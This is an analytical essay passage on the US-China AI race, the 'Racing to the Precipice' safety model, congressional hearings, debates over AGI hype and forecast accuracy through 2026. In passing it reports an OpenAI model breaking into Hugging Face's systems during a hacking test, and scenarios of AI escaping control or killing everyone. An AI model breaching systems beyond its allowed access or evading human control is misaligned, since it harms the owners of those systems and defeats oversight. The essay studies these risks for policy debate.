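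This plan needs the rival to stay behind, but an essay urging America to seek "complete dominance" gives the rival a strong reason to try to catch up. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes a similar objection, calling his account performative, meaning that it helps create the dangerous world he claims to describe. The paper draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who studied why states had so often failed to remove threats to all of humanity. Sears argued that leaders came to see each threat as a matter of national defense, which called for deterrence and military strength, rather than as a common problem.

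Ivanka Trump shared the essay on social media. A participant in an online discussion, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, thought this might have mattered more than anything the commission did, because her father values personal loyalty so highly. Some company leaders were making arguments similar to the essay's. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had signed the extinction statement the year before, called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

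The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024 (MeriTalk). The first, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and it did not mention safety. The commission wanted the government to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give the project's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before others.

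Its definition of AGI was muddled. AGI would be "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", so Congress could not have told whether the programme was meant to stop at AGI or continue to superintelligence. The evidence of a race was thin. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but there was no Chinese AGI project among the chapter's main findings. These were that China wanted AI for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles, and was having "mixed success".

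Nobody has shown that the essay led to the recommendation. The commission based its chapter partly on a hearing it held in February 2024, four months before Aschenbrenner published the essay. He probably supplied the idea of racing for AGI in particular.

### How a race can end in disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the standard account of why racing is dangerous, a short mathematical model of teams that all want to avoid a disaster but may cause one anyway.

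Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

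Suppose two teams have *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither knows how capable either of them is, and both begin with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 on average, so the team gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now one percentage point more likely to end in disaster, so it loses 0.005. The cut leaves the team better off overall, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

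The chance of disaster is now 50%, whichever team wins. Both teams are also worse off by their own standards. Each can expect a payoff of only 0.25 at the equilibrium. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had an even chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. For *n* teams, the safety level is the smaller of *μ*/(*en*) and 1.

Knowledge makes things worse in this example. If each team knows its own capability, the weaker it is the more precautions it drops. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team only has to stay out of the other's reach, so its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. The average lead between two such teams is a third, which leaves a two-thirds chance of disaster. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when one input changes at a time:

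| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Capability counts for twice as much (*μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publicity could plausibly change three of these inputs. It could add teams by advertising the prize, as when Musk founded xAI. A national project might reduce the number of teams by merging companies, which Armstrong and colleagues recommend, but the kind the commission wanted would also have raised enmity with China. Publicity affects enmity most directly, because a politician who describes AI as a contest between freedom and tyranny is in effect arguing that *e* is close to 1. It also gives teams information about their rivals with every product launch, test score or report about Chinese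 laboratories.

Publicity can do little to change *μ*, which measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, because it depends mostly on the technology. But funders could favour lines of research in which skipping precautions saves a team little time.

The last column also illustrates Aschenbrenner's case for a long lead. With *e* at 1, a leader who is 0.6 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.6, while one who is 0.1 ahead can maintain only 0.1. In the model, everyone's information is correct. In practice, a leader who wrongly believed that a rival had nearly caught up would presumably drop the same precautions as one whose rival really had, so exaggerated claims about China could be dangerous even if China was not racing.

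The model makes the acceleration argument coherent but does not provide evidence that it is true. It assumes that teams answer to no regulator and know exactly how much risk each shortcut adds. These teams have already taken the danger into account, so a warning would not help them. Real executives and ministers often have not considered the danger fully, and a good warning might make them more careful. The model omits this benefit, so it cannot be used to weigh the benefit against the extra enmity.

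### Congress hears about loss of control

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on China, which focuses on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's notice, *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025), placed the hearing "in the AI Arms Race", but several members wanted to talk about AI systems that no country could control.

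Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, spoke of China's "all-out push to dominate AGI", according to the committee's official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). He played a film clip, which he attributed to *The Matrix*, to illustrate a "rogue AI army". He said nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe", and announced an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

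Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected other remarks. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent superintelligence that the whole world would have to contain. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI.

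The witnesses also discussed the dangers of superintelligence alongside the race. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, described two races, the familiar contest with China for wealth and military strength and one of "humanity against time", because any nation that built superintelligence might lose control of it. He favoured competing hard in the first while holding narrow talks with China about the second. Jack Clark, by then head of policy at Anthropic, wrote in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025) that winning was "necessary but not sufficient" and that "we have to get safety right".

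Johnson asked whether safety and speed were in conflict. Clark said they had not been so far, and compared safety features in AI to the seat belts and airbags that help to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, thought too much emphasis on safety could slow America down, and doubted that anyone in China was having the same conversation. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported Beall's view that sensible federal rules now could prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he blamed for America's shortage of nuclear power.

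Transformer wrote that members had shown an understanding that would have been "unthinkable just months ago". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the hearing member by member in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, also thought some questions were excellent, but found that most of the talk was about the need to win. Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, said that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Tokuda asked about losing control only when her time had almost run out, so nobody answered.

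The same ideas about AI's power made some members more cautious and others more competitive, and often had both effects on the same person. The competition may have left the stronger impression. Carson, an Indiana Democrat, opened a 2026 session of the committee by recalling that the earlier hearing had made it "very clear" that the stakes of the competition with China "could not be higher".

### What members of Congress say about AGI

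A committee on China attracts members who worry about China, but *What Washington Says About AGI*, a blog post from January 2026, tried to cover everyone in Congress. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for each member's public statements on AI, and another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that competition played no part in the member's views, 50 that it was one reason among several, and 100 that it was the only reason.

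Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously. They came from both parties, though most of those who worried most about existential risk were Democrats. Most members who discussed AI were concerned with China, and the most conservative were more likely than the most progressive to be concerned only with China.

The post names 21 members who took AGI seriously. By its descriptions, seven of them, including Brett Guthrie and Nancy Mace, worried only or mainly about losing to China. The other fourteen had at least some concern about safety, though the author was unsure how much for a few of them. If believing in AGI reliably made politicians want to race, one would expect most of the 21 to be in the first group. The three members with technical training whom the post singles out, Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don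 Beyer, were among those most worried about safety. Understanding the technology may push people towards caution, or cautious people may be more likely to study it.

These numbers are only modestly reliable. The exercise cost about $300. The author spot-checked the scores and found them reasonable but noisy, and checked many of the quotations and found few errors. The data don't distinguish members who have said nothing from members whose statements the search missed. Readers of the post also pointed out that public statements are not the same as beliefs, and that a politician can express concern about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

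Still, the broad pattern is unlikely to be noise, and it is a problem for the acceleration argument. If hardly anyone in Congress took AGI seriously but most of those who spoke about AI were thinking of China, then the race framing did not depend on belief in superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz was already warning in 2016 that America must not cede leadership in AI to China and Russia.

### A race that justifies almost anything

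By early 2026 American politicians often used the phrase "AI arms race", and Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* collected examples. Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, spoke of an "AI arms race with China" in January while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive some environmental rules for refineries of critical minerals. Andy Barr, a fellow Kentucky Republican, said that America was close to losing the race because China was building coal-fired power stations, and called for more coal at home. The White House's AI plan had used the race to argue that companies must be free of "bureaucratic red tape".

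Democrats also invoked the race, often against the administration. Gregory Meeks cited it in support of his bill to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China, and said Trump's officials had been using the chips as leverage in trade talks. Politicians were therefore using the race to argue both for loosening rules on American companies and for tightening limits on what those companies could sell.

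Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition was real but that people used it "to unlock" other policies, such as overriding state laws and building infrastructure faster. He thought each policy should stand on its own merits. Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that members of Congress kept repeating that America had to win, and asked what strategies they had.

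Coal had political support in Kentucky long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and Barr would surely have found another argument for it. The harm to safety work is clearer where the policy concerns AI itself. Legislators who want to cancel state AI rules can say the rules help China, as supporters of a ten-year ban on such rules did in 2025. Anyone who defends the rules then has to answer a charge about national security. But this pressure comes from rivalry with China in general, and most people who apply it seldom mention superintelligence.

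### Would they have raced anyway?

People who defend the warnings about extinction often reply that companies would have raced for profit anyway. This argument is weak for 2015, when OpenAI began as a non-profit in a field that many people found embarrassing, but much stronger after November 2022. Google could see that a popular chatbot threatened its search business, and Microsoft could put the same technology into Bing, whether or not either company believed in superintelligence.

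The rivalry between the two governments also predates the publicity. The United States first imposed broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and the administration he represented would have wanted to lead in AI even if nobody had predicted superintelligence.

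In an ordinary commercial race, the second company still makes money, and a country that comes second can buy or copy most of what the winner has, so the model's *e* is well below 1. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, told readers that second place might be worth nothing. After 2022, talk of superintelligence probably added a reason to treat losing as intolerable rather than the race itself, and in the model this is the change that makes teams most reckless.

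People who badly want America to win the AI race with China need not oppose safety rules. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that America has about ten times as much computing power as China, and that the rules safety advocates were actually proposing would reduce progress by perhaps 1% or 2%. A unilateral pause would reduce it far more, but most people who want a pause want China to stop as well, under a treaty. The estimate is rough and America's lead may shrink, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a wide margin for audits and safety plans to decide who wins.

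### The same premises as a case for agreement

In *The Manhattan Trap*, published the month after the commission's report, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that if superintelligence is as powerful as the advocates of a race believe, racing to it looks like a terrible idea. They accepted for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments knew this and cared above all about survival.

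Three dangers follow from those premises. If China expected American superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the race was meant to protect.

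Many advocates of a race see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to race only if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how little trust an agreement might need if both sides understood how bad a race would be.

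To trust each other, governments still need some way to check what the others are doing, but they dislike inspections because inspectors may learn other secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be relatively easy to monitor, since it would need the largest data centres and would be separate from most civilian uses of AI. They concede that this would change if developers learned to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power. They may also have overestimated how separate the project would be, because companies train their commercial models in the largest data centres too.

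Aschenbrenner objects to treaties because rapid progress could make cheating too rewarding. The arms treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could have gained much by cheating. If a few months' lead in superintelligence is decisive, a state that cheated could dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman answer that such rapid progress would also make the system hardest to control, so that state might well destroy itself. Whether a government would find that reassuring depends on how likely it thinks loss of control is, and many of those who want to race think it fairly unlikely.

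Whether a government should race also depends on what it believes about its rival. In another of the paper's examples, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally disastrous. On those beliefs they should race, but if they put the chance that China will build one at 5%, they should hold back. An unsupported claim that China is racing towards AGI could therefore be enough to start a race.

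## 2025 and 2026: were expectations of AI inflated?

Claims about a technology can be as poorly supported as claims about a rival, and in 2025 several scholars argued that AGI was the leading example. Companies kept promising it and governments kept planning for it, they said, although nobody could check whether it was coming. Events in 2026 were an unusually hard test of both the promises and the scholars' doubts.

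### Promises that nobody can check

Belsunces Gonçalves introduced the idea of deep hype, or promises too distant for anyone to check, in an August 2025 paper. He argues that AGI holds the attention of investors and officials because so much about it is uncertain. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, rivalry between states, human survival and ethics.

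The arrival date of AGI matters most to governments. Belsunces Gonçalves thinks promoters benefit from calling AGI both imminent and decades away. If it is imminent, officials have little time to write rules and strong reasons to encourage investment, and if it is decades away, nobody can yet accuse the promoters of failing. He also thinks the dates they give often follow funding cycles and competition. Officials then plan for the future that companies describe and pay less attention to bias, pollution and lost jobs. He counts extinction among the "wishful worries", a term for imagined dangers that overshadow current ones.

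The dates Belsunces Gonçalves quotes don't get much later over time, though. In 2011 Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In 2024 Altman expected superintelligence within "a few thousand days" and Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026. In 2025 Hassabis said AGI would begin to happen in 2030. These are different people talking about slightly different things, but if forecasts had kept putting AGI 17 years away, as Legg's did, the predicted date would now be about 2042. Elon Musk's predictions fit the theory better. In a scorecard called *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), the anonymous blogger Intelligibberish complains that Musk had predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running. Belsunces Gonçalves also doesn't compare the dates with funding rounds, so his explanation for them remains a suspicion.

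David Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet, writes in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* that AI is not vaporware (a product a company advertises but never delivers), but that "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is". Until about 2022, he says, people used "machine learning" for what computers could already do and "artificial intelligence" for what they could not. Since then, people have used "AI" for spam filters, the best chatbots and machines that do not exist. He gives the example of a journalist who tried to live without AI for 48 hours and concluded that he couldn't check his email. Such loose usage can make superintelligence sound closer because spam filters work.

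### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton made a case that is easier to test in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity. They call it "normal" because they think it will change society about as fast as electricity did, over decades, and that people can stay in charge of it.

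They separate steps that talk of AGI often treats as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to use the products, and whole industries then reorganise around them. Each step has its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Similarly, 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

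Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is of little help to doctors who haven't yet noticed the disease.

Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the hype about sudden economic change on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professionals' everyday work. GPT-4, for example, reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorising law, which language models are good at. A lawyer's hardest work has no single right answer for a test to check.

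They also regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, as a speculative risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and then settled the question with more measurements. The risk of nuclear war is different, because we can't measure today how the next decade's politics will go.

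This affects policy because a defence against superintelligence can make an ordinary technology more dangerous. Someone who fears superintelligence will want few people to have powerful AI, and so may support licences for developers, a ban on releasing downloadable models, or limits on chip exports. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation. They think it would concentrate power in a few companies and leave thousands of products with the same flaws, much as worms once spread through computers that all ran Windows. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to absorb harm from any source. That includes screening orders for dangerous biological materials, securing infrastructure, researching how criminals use AI, and protecting the press and the labour market. They write that nonproliferation draws attention away from such defences.

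Narayanan had given up the distraction argument by then, and this one is narrower. The claim is that two sets of policies conflict, which would be true even if officials had unlimited attention. The policies do conflict over downloadable models, which help both defenders and attackers. But the essay also lists many measures that would help in either future, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more expertise in government. It counts about 700 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2024, so fear of superintelligence does not seem to have stopped ordinary lawmaking.

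Their later *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) gives another reason for the neglect of resilience. It says that resilience requires governments to get better at normal policymaking, which is hard for the sclerotic federal government, and that requirements are easier to justify for AI companies than for society at large. American officials were neglecting pandemic preparation long before Congress paid attention to superintelligence.

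### A forecast with dates, and a disappointing model

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the next few years. They filled it with numbers so that readers could check their forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival. OpenBrain's AI takes over programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. One ending has a negotiated slowdown, and in the other a superintelligence that does not share human goals kills everyone.

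Emily Bender called *AI 2027* "Big Tech fan fiction" and Gary Marcus called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an assessment by MIT Technology Review. The title was bolder than the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI but expected it to come somewhat later on average. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and smaller chances in every other year. She would consider 2027 the most likely year but still think there was an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive then. The team added a note about this distinction to its website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

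OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users found it only a modest improvement, and some were angry that OpenAI had withdrawn an older model they liked. The company soon restored that model for paying customers. Altman told reporters that month that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In January he had said that AI agents might join the workforce during 2025 and "materially change the output of companies". According to Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026), they did not do so on any large scale, and MIT Technology Review called 2025 "the great AI hype correction".

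Disappointment with GPT-5 won some readers over to Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned these readers that they might have misunderstood it. The thesis concerned how slowly society takes up new abilities, so even a brilliant GPT-5 would not have refuted it.

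People also began to ask whether AI was a bubble, meaning that investors were paying more for AI companies than the companies would ever earn. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* found inflated valuations and other "bubble-like characteristics", and companies that exaggerated their use of AI, but also real technical breakthroughs. Bubbles and real breakthroughs often occur together. Investors in internet companies lost fortunes in 2000, but the internet went on to do most of what its promoters had promised. A fall in share prices would therefore be weak evidence about whether AGI was near.

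The scenario's team also began 2026 with later dates. The milestone it tracked most closely was the automated coder, reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for this was then late 2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the leap to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029.

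In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, to mid-2028. This was partly because new models were completing longer programming tasks than the team had expected, and partly because Kokotajlo had changed his judgement of what an automated coder would need to do. He had assumed it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with an 80% success rate, but he lowered this to one year after using one new model. Preliminary figures in July put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

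The largest change came in November, when METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI's contribution explained perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected that, if nobody deliberately slowed down, some time in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

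The team published its reasons each time it changed its dates, and it moved them both earlier and later. A promoter protecting a promise would have little reason to do this, so the changes only superficially resemble the shifting dates that Belsunces Gonçalves describes.

### How the forecasts fared

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. In October 2026, he checked 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

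| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
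| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Todd had something to gain from this result, since critics had accused his 2025 article of repeating company hype, although he reported his own misses and anyone can check the figures. But his headline goes a little too far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey that asked people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were fairly close on most other tests, although they underestimated the score on a hacking test by 20 points.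 So this group's typical forecast for 2025 was already higher than Todd's for 2026.

The same forecasters may do well over one year and badly over two, because small errors in a growth rate compound. Todd blames his misses on assuming that progress would slow towards its pre-2024 pace. Forecasters of every opinion also tend to be overconfident. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could have fallen within more than half of them.

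AI's progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024 a survey asked more than 1,000 published AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. The following month an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about which calculations are inherently hard.

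Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", and most experts would have agreed at the time, so the forecast may have been hype even though it came true. The experts' forecast of 2054 also went beyond the evidence, in the other direction, but nobody accused them of hype.

### Right about machines, wrong about people

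Predictions of what AI systems could do have held up well, but predictions of their effects on society have not. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review judged *AI 2027* largely correct about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, hacking and coding, but badly wrong about society, the economy and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar pattern in Kokotajlo's earlier essay, written in 2021, about what 2026 would be like. They call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that its social ones mostly pointed the wrong way, which he conceded. Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

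This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory implies. The mathematical results do not count against it, because a proof is a nearly ideal task for AI. A computer can check it, a failed attempt harms nobody, and no organisation has to change how it works for the result to be true. The results do somewhat weaken the essay's secondary claims, however. The essay predicted that AI would far exceed human performance in relatively few intellectual tasks, and few people would have expected research mathematics to be one of them.

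Narayanan has since stated the theory's limits more plainly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 lecture to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work, because many of the limits on AI lie outside the laboratory, in laws, customers and institutions. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes the opposing side but identifies the same crux. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that lists of what it can't do no longer matter. METR's estimate makes the first half of that prediction more plausible but has no bearing on the second, since a company whose research goes twice as fast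 still has to sell its products to the same cautious hospitals.

For AI to kill everyone, it would have to be extremely capable, pursue aims that its makers did not intend, obtain the means to act on them and defeat whatever people did to stop it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis bears only on the first condition, because a system can do so while doing exactly what the mathematician asked. The proofs do remove one popular reason for dismissing the danger, which was that language models only recombine what they have read and could never do original intellectual work. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how companies, governments and armies behave, which even the best forecasters of AI have predicted poorly. The danger could therefore be smaller or larger than they think.

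### "A fairy tale"

On 10 September 2026, two days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport said that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026) argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, that larger language models would not be nearly enough, and that many key innovations are missing. Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old idea that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details.

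The autumn's proofs are compatible with Newport's view that something is still missing, since solving mathematical problems is not superintelligence, but they make his confidence harder to justify. He named systems that play games, predict the shapes of proteins and drive cars as examples of impressive AI that has little to do with language models, just as language models were producing some of the most impressive results in the field's history. The researchers who expected to wait until 2054 also thought that key innovations were missing. And if we don't know whether superintelligence is possible, as Newport says, it is hard to see how he can be sure that two particular companies won't achieve it. METR's November estimate also provided some of the technical detail about recursive self-improvement that he had found lacking.

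Newport also argues that people who believe they are racing to build the most powerful technology ever will care less about the damage they do on the way. This argument doesn't depend on his earlier ones. His example is the OpenAI test that ended with a model breaking into Hugging Face's systems. He thinks OpenAI was reckless because it badly wanted a good score on a hacking test that it saw as a step to superintelligence, though he allows that a planned share sale may also have contributed. He therefore wants the government to intervene against these companies, although he considers their promises and their warnings equally fanciful.

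### Crying wolf

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when a wolf appears. A similar argument about AI is that each dramatic prediction that fails makes people less willing to listen to later ones, including any that are correct. The argument applies even to honest people who are wrong too often or too early.

Some people have reasoned this way. Within days of GPT-5's release, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, wrote on social media that the "doomer" story of a sudden take-off had proved wrong. In September 2026, during the alarm over warnings from Anthropic's staff, Bolt (2026) cited an old prediction by Hinton in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an article on the conservative site Townhall. Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Radiologists are still in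 demand, and Hinton has admitted the mistake. But he was wrong more about how fast hospitals would change than about what software could learn to detect, so the mistake is weak evidence about whether he is wrong to fear loss of control. Sacks and Bolt may also have disliked the warnings already and welcomed a reason to reject them.

Research on disaster warnings partly supports the argument. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms, other things being equal. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that false alarms had little effect on evacuation in South Carolina, where two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders and then missed the state. Residents' experience of the first false alarm did little to change whether they left the second time. In a 2015 laboratory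 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, people used frost forecasts to decide whether to salt roads. Very frequent false alarms made their decisions worse, but moderate differences in the false alarm rate hardly mattered. People decided better when the forecast included a probability.

How much a failed prediction should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on how often good forecasters fail too. Suppose 200 people issue dated warnings about AI, and 100 of them are reliable. A listener who knows nothing else should think each person 50% likely to be reliable. Because the future is hard to predict, 40% of the reliable people's forecasts fail, compared with 90% of the others'. After everyone has made one forecast, 40 reliable people and 90 unreliable people have been wrong. The listener should now think each of these 130 people 31% likely to be reliable (40 in 130), down from 50%.

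Now suppose that all 130 try again. Of the 40 reliable ones, 24 (60%) succeed, and of the 90 others, 9 (10%) do. A warner who was wrong the first time and right the second therefore has a 24 in 33 chance, or 73%, of being reliable. She is more credible than when she started, because in this example unreliable people fail so often that one success is stronger evidence than one failure. A second failure would have lowered that probability to about 16%.

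The example assumes that people keep track of which predictions succeed and which fail. A minister who stopped listening after the first failure will not hear about the success. She may also remember the failure as worse than it was, as did any readers who took *AI 2027* to promise AGI in 2027. And she learns nothing about a forecaster's reliability from a prediction too vague to fail, since unreliable forecasters can make it as safely as reliable ones. People who warn about AI therefore have a good reason to give dates and numbers, even though these can embarrass them.

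Extinction warnings are harder to score than forecasts of revenue or mathematics. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade leaves up to a 90% chance that it doesn't happen. If it doesn't, people will probably say he raised a false alarm, but the outcome will be only weak evidence against his estimate. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the true risk was 10% or zero. A decade without disaster should lower her confidence in the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%. A disaster would show that the warning was justified, but too late for anyone to act on it.

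## October 2025 to December 2026: warnings from inside the labs and Washington's response

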